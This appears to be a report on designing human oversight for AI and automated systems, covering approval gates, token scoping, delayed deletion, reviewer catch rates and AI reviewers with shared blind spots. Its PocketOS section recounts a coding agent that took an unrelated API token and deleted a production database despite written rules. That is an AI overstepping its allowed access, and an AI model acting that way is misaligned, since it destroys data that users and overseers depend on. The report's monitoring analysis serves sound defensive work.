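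Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, describes a trial of a "nearly hard stop" for clinicians who prescribed warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. This is good evidence that a strong stop changes what people do, but the trial covered only one pair of drugs, and a doctor facing a hard stop is in a different position from an engineer approving a colleague's code.

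A gate ensures that an action reaches a reviewer in time and that a refusal stops it. It doesn't help the reviewer catch more errors, as Cigna's batch sign-offs show. A more useful gate for Deloitte would have required staff to attach a copy of the cited page to each footnote, because nobody could have done that for a book that did not exist.

### What happens when nobody answers

An organisation also has to decide what a gate does when the reviewer is asleep or busy. If a request is approved automatically after an hour without an answer, and reviewers miss that deadline for 20% of requests, then reach cannot exceed 0.8, however good the reviewers are. If the request lapses instead, a missed deadline only delays the action.

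Refusal is therefore the right default for most actions, but not all. The Pennsylvania trial stopped after six months because four patients who needed one of the drugs had their treatment delayed. The delays could have harmed them, although according to Penn Medicine none did.

The safe default depends on which outcome does more damage. At Cigna the proposed action was a denial, so refusing it would mean paying the claim or sending it for ordinary review. The default for a gun alert is harder to choose, because withholding the alert could leave a real gunman unreported. If nobody validates the alert within a minute, it should probably go to a second validator and, if that person doesn't respond either, to the police with a warning that nobody has checked it. These recommendations rest on reasoning about the cases, and the time limits would need testing.

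### Cancellations and objections that bind

At Kenwood, the cancellation was a message that people could overlook. To make it binding, the district could give each alert a number and a status, and show new alerts only to its safety staff. The system would send an alert to the police once staff validated it, or close it if they cancelled it. A dispatcher who received a call about an alert would first look up its number, and would send armed officers to a closed alert only if the caller reported something new, such as seeing a weapon.

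This keeps a principal free to report what they have seen and prevents an old picture from starting a response after the safety staff have dismissed it. The evidence is thin and consists mostly of Charles County's good experience with a shorter recipient list.

The GPT-4o testers needed a different arrangement, because their doubts were not yet a finding. OpenAI could have given one person the power to block a launch and written down the grounds for doing so. For example, if two testers independently described behaviour that the Model Spec prohibits, the launch would wait up to five working days while someone tested for it. The time limit would keep a vague objection from holding up an update indefinitely. The person who can block a launch should not also be responsible for the usage figures it is meant to improve.

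Reviewers may not use their power to block an action. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, analysed more than a million technology changes that firms made in 2019. Its *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) reports that the firms' change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards rejected none all year. The FCA questioned whether these boards were an effective check.

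The 90% figure is less damning than it sounds. Only 3.8% of the major changes that firms deployed led to an incident, so even a perfect board would have approved the great majority. The boards that rejected nothing are more worrying, although they may have encouraged people to prepare better.

### Separate identities and least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. An organisation can limit which operations the agent may perform, on which systems, and for how long. The agent then can't carry out a dangerous action it has no permission for, even if no reviewer is watching. For example, an agent that updates website addresses could have permission to edit those addresses for an hour and no permission to delete anything.

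The agent also needs its own identity. If it works under an engineer's login, the system can't distinguish the agent's actions from the engineer's, which makes it hard to enforce a rule that somebody else must approve a change. With separate identities, the engineer can approve the agent's proposal as a second party, though a colleague may still judge it better. Administrators can also cut off the agent without locking out the engineer.

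The case for this control rests mainly on expert judgement and on incidents such as the Cost Explorer deletion. In the opinion piece *When the machine should stop and call a human*, company founder Bolling (2026) notes that OWASP, a software security organisation, has moved "excessive agency" from sixth to third on its list of risks in AI applications. Bolling also recounts that OpenAI's agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for three days before OpenAI's security team realised whose agents they were. Monitoring can be too slow to replace limits on access, at least when agents work quickly.

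### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it had a login problem. It looked for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the database, to delete the storage volume that held the data.

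In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's system accepted the command because the token was valid, and deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. A customer who deleted the same volume by hand on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

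Crane had given the agent written safety rules, and says that Cursor's own instructions also told it not to run destructive commands unless a user asked. When Crane asked why it had deleted the data, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That list is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible but inaccurate explanation of its behaviour. The deletion itself is much better evidence that written instructions cannot be relied on to block an action.

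Crane and Railway disagree about how far a token's access could be limited. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and complains that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's set-up process made the broadest option the easiest to choose.

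Both points can be true, because those limits restrict only where a token works. If Crane's token had to manage domains for the live service, limiting it to that project might still have let it delete the project's database. Crane also asked for limits on what a token can do, and a token limited to domain changes could not have deleted the database.

The problem was not specific to AI. Eleven days earlier, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, had used the same command to delete the wrong one of two volumes. Railway's support staff replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. An "Are you sure?" prompt might not have helped, because the customer did mean to delete a volume but had picked the wrong one.

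### What delayed deletion and separate backups change

Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs, so the command now schedules a deletion (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026). Abdelwahab's earlier description of how the website did this shows that the software delays deletion by default and calculates when the real deletion will happen. Until then, the customer can cancel.

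This delay means a deletion becomes permanent two days after the command runs, rather than immediately. Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the delay would have left Crane more than 47 hours to restore the volume.

Backups also help, provided that whatever destroys the original can't destroy the copy too. According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the command removed both. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. The table shows how each arrangement would have affected PocketOS.

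| Arrangement | Last chance to undo the deletion | Bookings at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate deletion, as Crane understood it that weekend | When the command ran | Three months |
| 48-hour delay | Two days later | None, if someone cancels in time |
| Daily backup that the agent's token can't delete | For as long as the backup exists | Up to one day |

PocketOS got its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane confirming on Monday 27 April that Railway had recovered it. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, but Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway used.

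The recovery didn't undo all the harm. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than a day after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. A backup that nobody knows about, or that takes three days to restore, can preserve the data but does much less to protect the business while the data is missing.

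Delayed deletion still permanently deletes the data if nobody cancels within 48 hours. PocketOS would have noticed, because its customers depended on the database every day. A company might not miss an archive that it opens twice a year, so it would depend on someone reading Railway's email, which includes a link to restore the volume.

The delay can also confuse people. In August 2026, a customer posting as meirelon in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* saw deleted volumes still listed, concluded that the delete command had failed and kept repeating it. Clearer labels could prevent this confusion.

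A delay on deleting volumes does not prevent every kind of data loss. An agent with access to the database could delete or overwrite individual records and leave the volume in place. Separate backups would help restore those records, so organisations have good reason to use both.

Crane also wanted destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggested typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name would not be enough, since an agent can type it. A text message to a person's phone would work better, as long as the agent can't access the phone. But many companies delete temporary volumes automatically, and would have to redesign those processes if each deletion needed a person's approval. A delay lets them keep those processes mostly unchanged.

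### Staged release and rollback

A staged release limits how much harm a bad change can do before anyone notices. The company first gives the change to perhaps 1% of users, watches for problems, then widens the release in steps. If a measurement crosses a set limit, the system stops the release and restores the previous version.

Amazon's outage on 5 March 2026, which cost it 6.3 million orders in about six hours, shows how much this could save. If the change had first gone to 5% of customers and Amazon had reversed it after one hour, the loss would have been about 52,500 orders. (This assumes that orders were spread evenly over the six hours, and that the change could have affected only those customers.)

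The FCA found that firms making smaller and more frequent releases had fewer problems than those with long release cycles. This correlation may arise because better-run firms are able to release more often. Firms also told the FCA that they needed well-tested plans for reversing a change.

Staging helps only if the company measures the right thing at each step. OpenAI did not do this in its small A/B test of the GPT-4o update, so the test gave no warning. Some actions also need a check beforehand because nobody can undo them, such as a court filing that a judge has read or police pointing guns at a teenager.

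### Whether approvals make changes safer

Approvals take time, and some kinds may not make software changes safer. *Accelerate* (2019), a report on a survey of software professionals by Google's DORA research programme, found that those who needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA based this rating on the speed and stability of their releases. It found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

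According to DORA, waiting for approval makes teams save up changes and release them together. If a team makes ten changes a week and the approval board meets monthly, the team releases about 40 at once. When something breaks, it has 40 possible causes to examine, some of which may interact.

The finding comes from an old survey. Organisations with fragile systems may be more likely to set up approval boards, which would make the boards look worse than they are. The FCA's results are also more favourable to formal control, since firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents.

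DORA recommends that a teammate approve every change before it goes live, although its result is sometimes taken as an argument against all gates. Its current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, recommends that the system enforce this approval when an engineer submits code, with extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. A teammate can usually answer sooner than a board and is more likely to understand the code.

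Newer evidence on committees is similar. Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing code, reports that organisations using cross-department committees had delivery scores 40–60% lower than those with very complex multi-step approvals. The company has a commercial interest in faster releases, and its finding concerns speed more than safety.

AI has since increased the number of changes that need checking. Summarising that year's research in *DORA 2025*, Harvey (2025) says that AI speeds up software delivery but often makes it less stable. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to a rise in changes without strong automated testing and quick feedback. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) warns that code can pile up in front of manual security reviews, and that testing and approval have to grow with the volume. Teammates may therefore become the bottleneck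 that boards used to be, unless automated tests take over more of the routine checking.

### Placing a few gates at irreversible steps

People who find a check slow or pointless look for ways around it. Many hospitals keep medicines in locked cabinets that release a drug once a pharmacist has checked the prescription, with an override for urgent cases. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes nurses bypassing the pharmacist by using the override in non-urgent cases. Their reasons included queues at the cabinet and confusion about the rules.

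Prescription warnings have a similar problem. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct, but the habit of overriding alerts makes it easier to dismiss one that matters. In a review of hard stops covered by TechTarget, one study attributed clinicians' acceptance of the stops to how rarely they appeared.

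An organisation can keep gates rare by reserving them for irreversible steps that could do serious harm. A rough calculation helps to find those steps. Suppose a check costs £10 in staff time, one action in 2,000 is harmful, and the reviewer stops 60% of the harmful ones. If a harmful action costs £50,000, each check prevents £15 of loss on average and is worth doing. If the company can undo most of the harm, so that a harmful action costs only £1,000, each check prevents an average loss of 30p and isn't worth the £10.

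Making an action reversible can therefore remove the need for prior approval. With a 48-hour delay on deletions, Railway's customers have less reason to approve each one in advance. A request to delete a volume immediately would skip that delay, so it would deserve a second person's approval.

Amazon's 90-day reset followed roughly this approach. The company has not published figures on whether outages fell, so the reset is not evidence that the approach works.

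An organisation will sometimes choose the wrong steps to gate. It can correct this by looking at its incidents and near misses, adding a gate where an irreversible action got through and removing gates whose burden far outweighs the harm they prevent.

### Emergency access

Even a well-placed approval gate will sometimes block an urgent fix, such as one for an outage at 3 a.m. when no reviewer is awake. Without an official way to bypass it, people will store a password with broad access for emergencies, and an AI agent may find it.

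Hospitals have an emergency override called "breaking the glass", which lets clinicians authorise themselves to open a patient's record they lack permission to see, and logs that they did so. For a production system, an engineer could give a reason and receive access under their own name for an hour, with a message sent automatically to a manager. On the next working day, someone else would review what the engineer did. Agents should not be able to grant themselves this access, because an agent that treats any obstacle as an emergency could override the control whenever it was blocked.

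Emergency access can easily become routine. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and about 45% of all users had done so. Reviewing 50,000 of these accesses at two minutes each would take one person nearly 1,700 hours, or about a year of work. Reviewers can make little use of a log that long unless software first picks out the suspicious entries.

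Emergency changes made up 3–5% of all changes across the banks and other financial firms in the FCA's sample, but almost 20% at some of them. A firm with 35,000 changes a year, the average in the sample, would have about 1,400 emergencies a year at 4%, or four a day, which a colleague could review properly. At 20% it would have 7,000, or about 19 a day, which suggests that staff are using the emergency route to avoid the normal one.

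In the FCA's data, about 1.5% of emergency changes led to a new incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The FCA suggests that people may take more care in an emergency, but also that firms may not record a new incident when one is already open. The figures are therefore only mildly reassuring about changes that skip the usual checks.

A high share of emergencies is often a sign that the normal process is too slow. DORA recommends making it fast enough for emergencies too. The cabinet research suggests getting prescriptions written promptly, so that nurses need to override less often, and asking for a reason for each override, so that managers can see recurring problems.

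Reviewing emergency access afterwards can discourage misuse but comes too late to prevent harm, so the emergency login should leave some protections in place. An engineer restoring a service at night may need to restart servers or roll back a release, but will almost never need to delete the backups.

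## How to keep reviewers effective and test whether they are

Even behind a gate that nobody can bypass, reviewers need time to examine what reaches them. Suppose an organisation has six reviewers, each with six hours a day for reviews, and a proper check takes five minutes. Together they can check 432 outputs a day. The AI system produces 1,200, of which 24 are harmful. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

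If the reviewers look at every output, they have 108 seconds for each. Suppose they then catch 15% of the harmful ones, or 3.6 a day. If they instead fully check 400 outputs that include 80% of the harmful ones, they see 19.2 harmful outputs a day. If they catch 60% of those, they stop 11.5 a day, about three times as many. The result depends heavily on how well the organisation chooses the 400.

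| What the reviewers check | Harmful outputs they see | Catch rate | Stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,200, quickly | 24 | 15% | 3.6 |
| 400 chosen at random | 8 | 60% | 4.8 |
| 400 that include half of the harmful outputs | 12 | 60% | 7.2 |
| 400 that include 80% of them | 19.2 | 60% | 11.5 |
| 400 that include all of them | 24 | 60% | 14.4 |

Under these assumptions, fully checking even a random 400 outputs stops more harmful ones than skimming everything. Sorting does worse than skimming only if the 400 include less than a quarter of the harmful outputs, which could happen if forgers learn which payments nobody checks. The comparison also depends on the catch rates. If skimming caught 30% of harmful outputs, it would stop as many as full checks on a selection containing half of them.

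The Superior Court of Los Angeles has this problem. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. Court staff review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year and have about four minutes for each, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). Research assistants on the study needed 14 minutes per request to work through the legal requirements. At that pace, the court would need about 7,000 staff hours a year instead of 2,000. In an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

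### Sorting by consequence

There is only poor evidence for choosing which outputs to review by how confident the AI system is in them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with more than 420 people without specialist training. Using confidence to decide whether to accept the AI's answer or the human's raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, a gain the study was far too small to distinguish from chance. The possible gain was also small, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. In tests of spotting deception, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right. Experts reviewing work in their own field might add more.

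The same confidence threshold can also send reviewers very different numbers of cases, depending on how the model is configured. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used eight configurations of GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions from the UK Parliament by topic. All were 68% to 70% accurate, but a rule that flagged every answer scoring below 0.99 would have sent a person between 0.9% and 41% of the answers. The six reviewers would get between 11 and 492 cases a day, and 492 would be more than they can handle. Some of this variation may come from how the software extracted the score, which in some configurations could be taken from text before the model's final answer.

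Sorting outputs by consequence avoids the need to predict which ones are wrong. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) recommends considering how much damage an action could do, whether anyone can undo it, how quickly it must happen, whether a reliable check exists and whether an attacker might exploit it. Software can look up some of the relevant facts directly, such as the size of a payment or whether the account is new.

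Suppose 4 of the 24 harmful outputs would each cost £50,000 and the other 20 would each cost £500, so that the four large ones account for £200,000 of the £210,000 at risk. A rule that sends every large payment to a reviewer would cover 95% of the money, even if it missed most of the errors. Its main weakness is that a forger who learns the limit can keep payments below it.

The six reviewers have time for 32 more checks a day, which they could spend on a random sample of the 800 outputs that the sorting left out. Over 20 working days they would check 640 outputs. About four would be harmful if the sorting selects 80% of the harmful outputs, or about ten if it selects only half. Reviewers would miss some of these, so it could take several months to tell the difference. Without a sample, though, the organisation would have little idea how well its sorting works.

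### Recording a judgement first

A wrong suggestion can mislead even experienced reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

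One remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's, so that they have an independent view to compare it with. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which this and similar methods reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least for one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such methods failed to reduce the bias.

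In a randomised trial with 70 US doctors, recording their own judgement before consulting an AI made no significant difference to their overall score (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025, *From Tool to Teammate*). The 27 doctors who used the AI from the start of each case scored 85%. The other 43 scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting it. Those who started with the AI did 8.9 percentage points better than the others on the final diagnosis and next steps.

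This is good evidence that judging first doesn't always improve decisions, but weak evidence about whether it helps people catch errors. The AI scored at least 87% alone, so a doctor who copied it would usually have done well. The scores also combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. An organisation might reasonably accept slightly worse routine decisions if its reviewers caught more of the rare, disastrous errors, but it would need to measure whether they do.

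Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer should add little time when the reviewer has to work through the case anyway. The doctors who did this took about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. It adds more time when the AI would otherwise save most of the work, so it makes most sense for cases where a mistake would have the worst consequences.

The AI's answer also has to be independent of the reviewer's. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. The safest arrangement is to have the AI answer before it receives the reviewer's answer, and to show the reviewer the AI's answer only after they have recorded their own. The organisation can then use the records to count how often reviewers abandon a correct answer for a wrong one.

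### Warning professionals about a biased AI

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to test whether they would correct an AI that discriminated. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

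Each participant saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay, and participants earned more if they chose someone who had done well. 460 participants had no AI, 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

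Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without an AI they had tended to favour women, but with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

Participants often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences, so their overrides did not remove its bias. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, but those who had it earned no more than those who didn't. Like most of Green's evidence, this result concerns judgements about people and may not apply to checking an invoice.

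In interviews after the experiment, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test this, but such data could help because someone who sees one pair of applicants at a time can't see a pattern across hundreds. Gaube, Langer and colleagues' *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a separate layer of oversight for such patterns, in which someone examines results across many cases and can have the system changed.

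### Whether explanations help

Explanations can help reviewers find mistakes, but they can also make wrong answers more persuasive. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The explanations therefore seem to have made people somewhat more willing to agree, but no better at noticing errors.

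The format of the AI's answer also affects how accurate reviewers are. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those with no AI. The gain was 5 points for a diagnosis with little or no explanation and 2.5 points for a list of five possible diagnoses, but either of these gains could be due to chance.

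Radiologists deferred most to the list. When its first diagnosis was wrong, they followed it at least 63% of the time, compared with about 30% for the step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% for the plain diagnosis. The step-by-step format was therefore not clearly better than the plain one at helping radiologists reject wrong advice. The AI was also right more often when it wrote out its steps. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where it was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, so much of the benefit may have come from better diagnoses.

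*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. This suggests giving reviewers evidence they can check quickly. A payments clerk, for example, would probably find it more useful to see the account number on the invoice next to the one on file than to read a paragraph on why the payment looks normal.

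Worledge and colleagues tested this approach with 66 law students, who each reviewed 12 debt cases. Some of the students, chosen at random, also saw an AI's recommendation on each legal requirement, with quotations linked to the court documents. Those students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster than the others. They gained most where the relevant facts were scattered over many pages.

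The students with the AI caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students without it avoided. They had up to ten minutes per case, far more than the court's staff have. The result is encouraging for the use of cited evidence, but it doesn't show how well the method works under the court's time pressure.

The consulting firm BCG recommends that AI systems also show reviewers the evidence against an output. For example, a system that marks an application as complete should point out that one of the supporting documents may be incomplete. This advice is sensible, but BCG gives no experimental results for it.

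### Plans, shorter blocks and unaided practice

Reviewing a plan first lets people judge the whole task before its details. People who review only the parts can miss a problem with the whole, as Xu and colleagues found. Their AI broke questions into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, but did not raise it on tests of deception. In those tests, the AI asked people about the subject of a conversation, such as gardening, but never whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Someone who approves an agent's commands one by one can miss a problem in the same way, because each command may look reasonable even if the task does not.

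Claude Code users often reject the plans it proposes, but they can also approve one without reading it. One design in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) makes people respond to at least one prompt about the plan before giving their final assessment. An organisation could copy this design and plant a few flawed plans to see whether reviewers notice the flaws. It would still need to review any irreversible step separately, because an agent may depart from its plan.

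Review sessions should be short enough for people to stay attentive. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, although tiredness may not be the only reason. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. These were design workshops, so they show what people found workable but not how many errors they caught.

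The best block length probably varies with the work. The six reviewers could start with 45-minute blocks, or nine full checks, and then compare how many errors they catch early and late in a block. If breaks take 10% of the reviewers' time, the team can check 389 outputs a day, which is no longer enough to cover the 400.

Reviewers also need to practise the task without the AI because, as Bainbridge warned, skills fade with disuse. Each reviewer could work through a few cases a week unaided and then compare the results with a colleague's. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people practised fractions, some of them with an AI assistant, and then took a test without it. Feedback on people's own thinking reduced how much they left to the AI. Fractions are very different from professional work, but an unaided test is a simple way to find out whether reviewers can still do the job.

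### When an AI reviewer shares the first system's blind spots

A second AI can check every output and doesn't get tired. In a 2025 security contest that Ghanem describes, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 flaws planted in software. Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its testers did. But a second AI adds little protection if it tends to miss the errors that the first one makes.

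Ghanem proposes measuring this with a coincident-failure ratio:

**coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the first system's own errors ÷ miss rate on errors planted independently**

A ratio of 1 means the two systems fail independently, while a higher ratio means they tend to fail together. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of planted errors. If it were equally good at finding the first system's errors, about 5 of the 24 harmful outputs would get past it each day. If 12 get past it, its miss rate on those errors is 50% and the ratio is 2.5. To calculate the ratio, people have to audit a sample of outputs the AI reviewer approved, because its records won't include the errors it missed.

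Using different models helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. Ghanem cites a study in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of the same program. The versions often failed on the same inputs, although letting three of them vote cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study, combining five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same public data, so using a different supplier doesn't guarantee that errors will be independent.

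Agreement between copies of one model is even weaker evidence. All eight of Yorke's configurations agreed on the topic of each of about 900 parliamentary questions, but human coders had chosen a different topic for 191 of them. The human labels may contain mistakes too, but the configurations' agreement was not enough to show that their labels were correct.

An AI reviewer is therefore most useful when it uses different information or a different method from the system it checks. If both see only a convincing forged invoice, both may accept it. An ordinary program that compares the invoice's account number with the supplier's record can't be fooled by the invoice's wording, but it will miss any kind of fraud nobody wrote a rule for.

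Shared blind spots do the most damage when the AI reviewer also decides which outputs people see. The errors it misses then end up among the 800 outputs that nobody checks, which is another reason to sample those outputs at random.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that an organisation places in a reviewer's queue. Suppose the six reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, a measured catch rate of 60% with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. If their queue contains 19.2 harmful outputs a day, they probably stop between 9 and 14 of them.

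If they caught 35 of 50 the next month, the rise to 70% could easily be chance. With 200 seeded errors, the interval around 60% would narrow to 53–67%. The test is even less suitable for ranking individuals, because someone who caught 5 of 8 errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 31% to 86%.

Fifty seeded errors spread over 20 working days would take up less than 1% of the reviewers' time. Putting them all into one day would be a poor test, because harmful outputs would rise from about 5% of the queue to 15%, and reviewers would probably notice and become more careful than usual.

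The measured rate can still be too high for other reasons:

- The errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Copies of past mistakes are more realistic, especially those that earlier reviewers missed.
- Reviewers may learn to recognise the test, for instance because every fake invoice uses the same template, or they may warn each other.
- Someone who rejects everything will score 100%, so the organisation also has to measure how often reviewers reject harmless outputs.

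A catch rate also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. The organisation should add new kinds to the planted errors whenever a real error gets through, though this may lower the measured rate even if the reviewers haven't got worse.

Seeded errors must not cause real harm when reviewers miss them. The software that executes actions should identify each seeded error by a hidden label and block it. It should also log whether a reviewer's refusal would have stopped the action, so that the test measures the stopping rate as well.

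BCG recommends telling reviewers when they have missed a planted error, and says these reminders are often sufficient to keep them careful. It warns that too many would slow the work and too few might have no effect. BCG provides no figures, but an organisation can check the claim by seeing whether its reviewers' catch rate rises.

### Comparing the override rate with known errors

The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change, means little unless the organisation knows how often the AI is wrong. BCG gives the example of a system that is expected to be wrong 20% of the time but whose reviewers flag only 5% of its outputs. Even if every flag were correct, the reviewers would catch only a quarter of the errors.

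The gap was more extreme at the Los Angeles court. Worledge and colleagues examined a random sample of 92 requests and found six with defects that should have prevented judgment. The court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements the researchers checked.

A low override rate can also be healthy. In the example, 4.8% of the outputs in the reviewers' queue are harmful. If reviewers catch 60% of these and reject nothing else, their override rate is 2.9%. A rate that matches the known error rate doesn't show that the review works, either. Reviewers who rejected 20% of outputs at random would match the rate in BCG's example but catch only 20% of the errors. The Joint Research Centre's participants often overrode their AI and still made discriminatory decisions.

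The known error rate can be misleading too. Yorke raised one configuration's measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, without changing any answers, by dropping every question on which the eight configurations disagreed. If a supplier reported the higher figure, the system's error rate would appear to be 21% instead of 30%, and reviewers who overrode 20% of outputs would appear to be catching nearly every error. The organisation should measure the error rate on its own cases and repeat the measurement when the model changes.

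It is safer to have a second person examine a random sample of both approvals and rejections, without seeing the first reviewer's decisions, than to set a target for the override rate. Reviewers could easily meet such a target by rejecting outputs over trivial faults.

### Review time, queue age and skipped reviews

Review times can expose reviews that are too short to be real, as they did at Cigna. But a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, and if managers set a minimum time, people will wait for the timer before they click. It helps to log which documents a reviewer opened and to look at the fastest reviews as well as the average. Falling times aren't always a bad sign, since the law students with cited evidence were both faster and more accurate.

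Queue age shows whether reviews will happen in time. If the sorting sends the six reviewers 500 cases a day and they can check 432, the backlog grows by 68 a day. After ten days it is 680 cases, or more than a day and a half of work. An urgent case can be overlooked in the average age, so the organisation should compare each case's age with that case's point of no return. Reviewers can lower the queue age without properly reviewing cases, by approving them unread or by closing and reopening them to reset the clock, so a sudden fall is a good reason to check the catch rate.

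To measure the share of actions that skipped review, an organisation has to use records from the system that carries out the actions, because a review log lists only what reached a reviewer. A company can check every payment in the bank's records for a matching approval and investigate those without one. In the example, 768 of the 1,200 daily outputs skip review because the organisation decided they could, so it should count these separately from outputs that needed an approval and didn't get one.

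That second number can be zero even when reviewers approve actions without really checking them. Staff can also keep it low by labelling risky actions as routine or by splitting a large payment into several below the limit. Adding up payments to the same account over a week would expose some of the splitting, and the random sample of unreviewed outputs would reveal some of the wrong labels.
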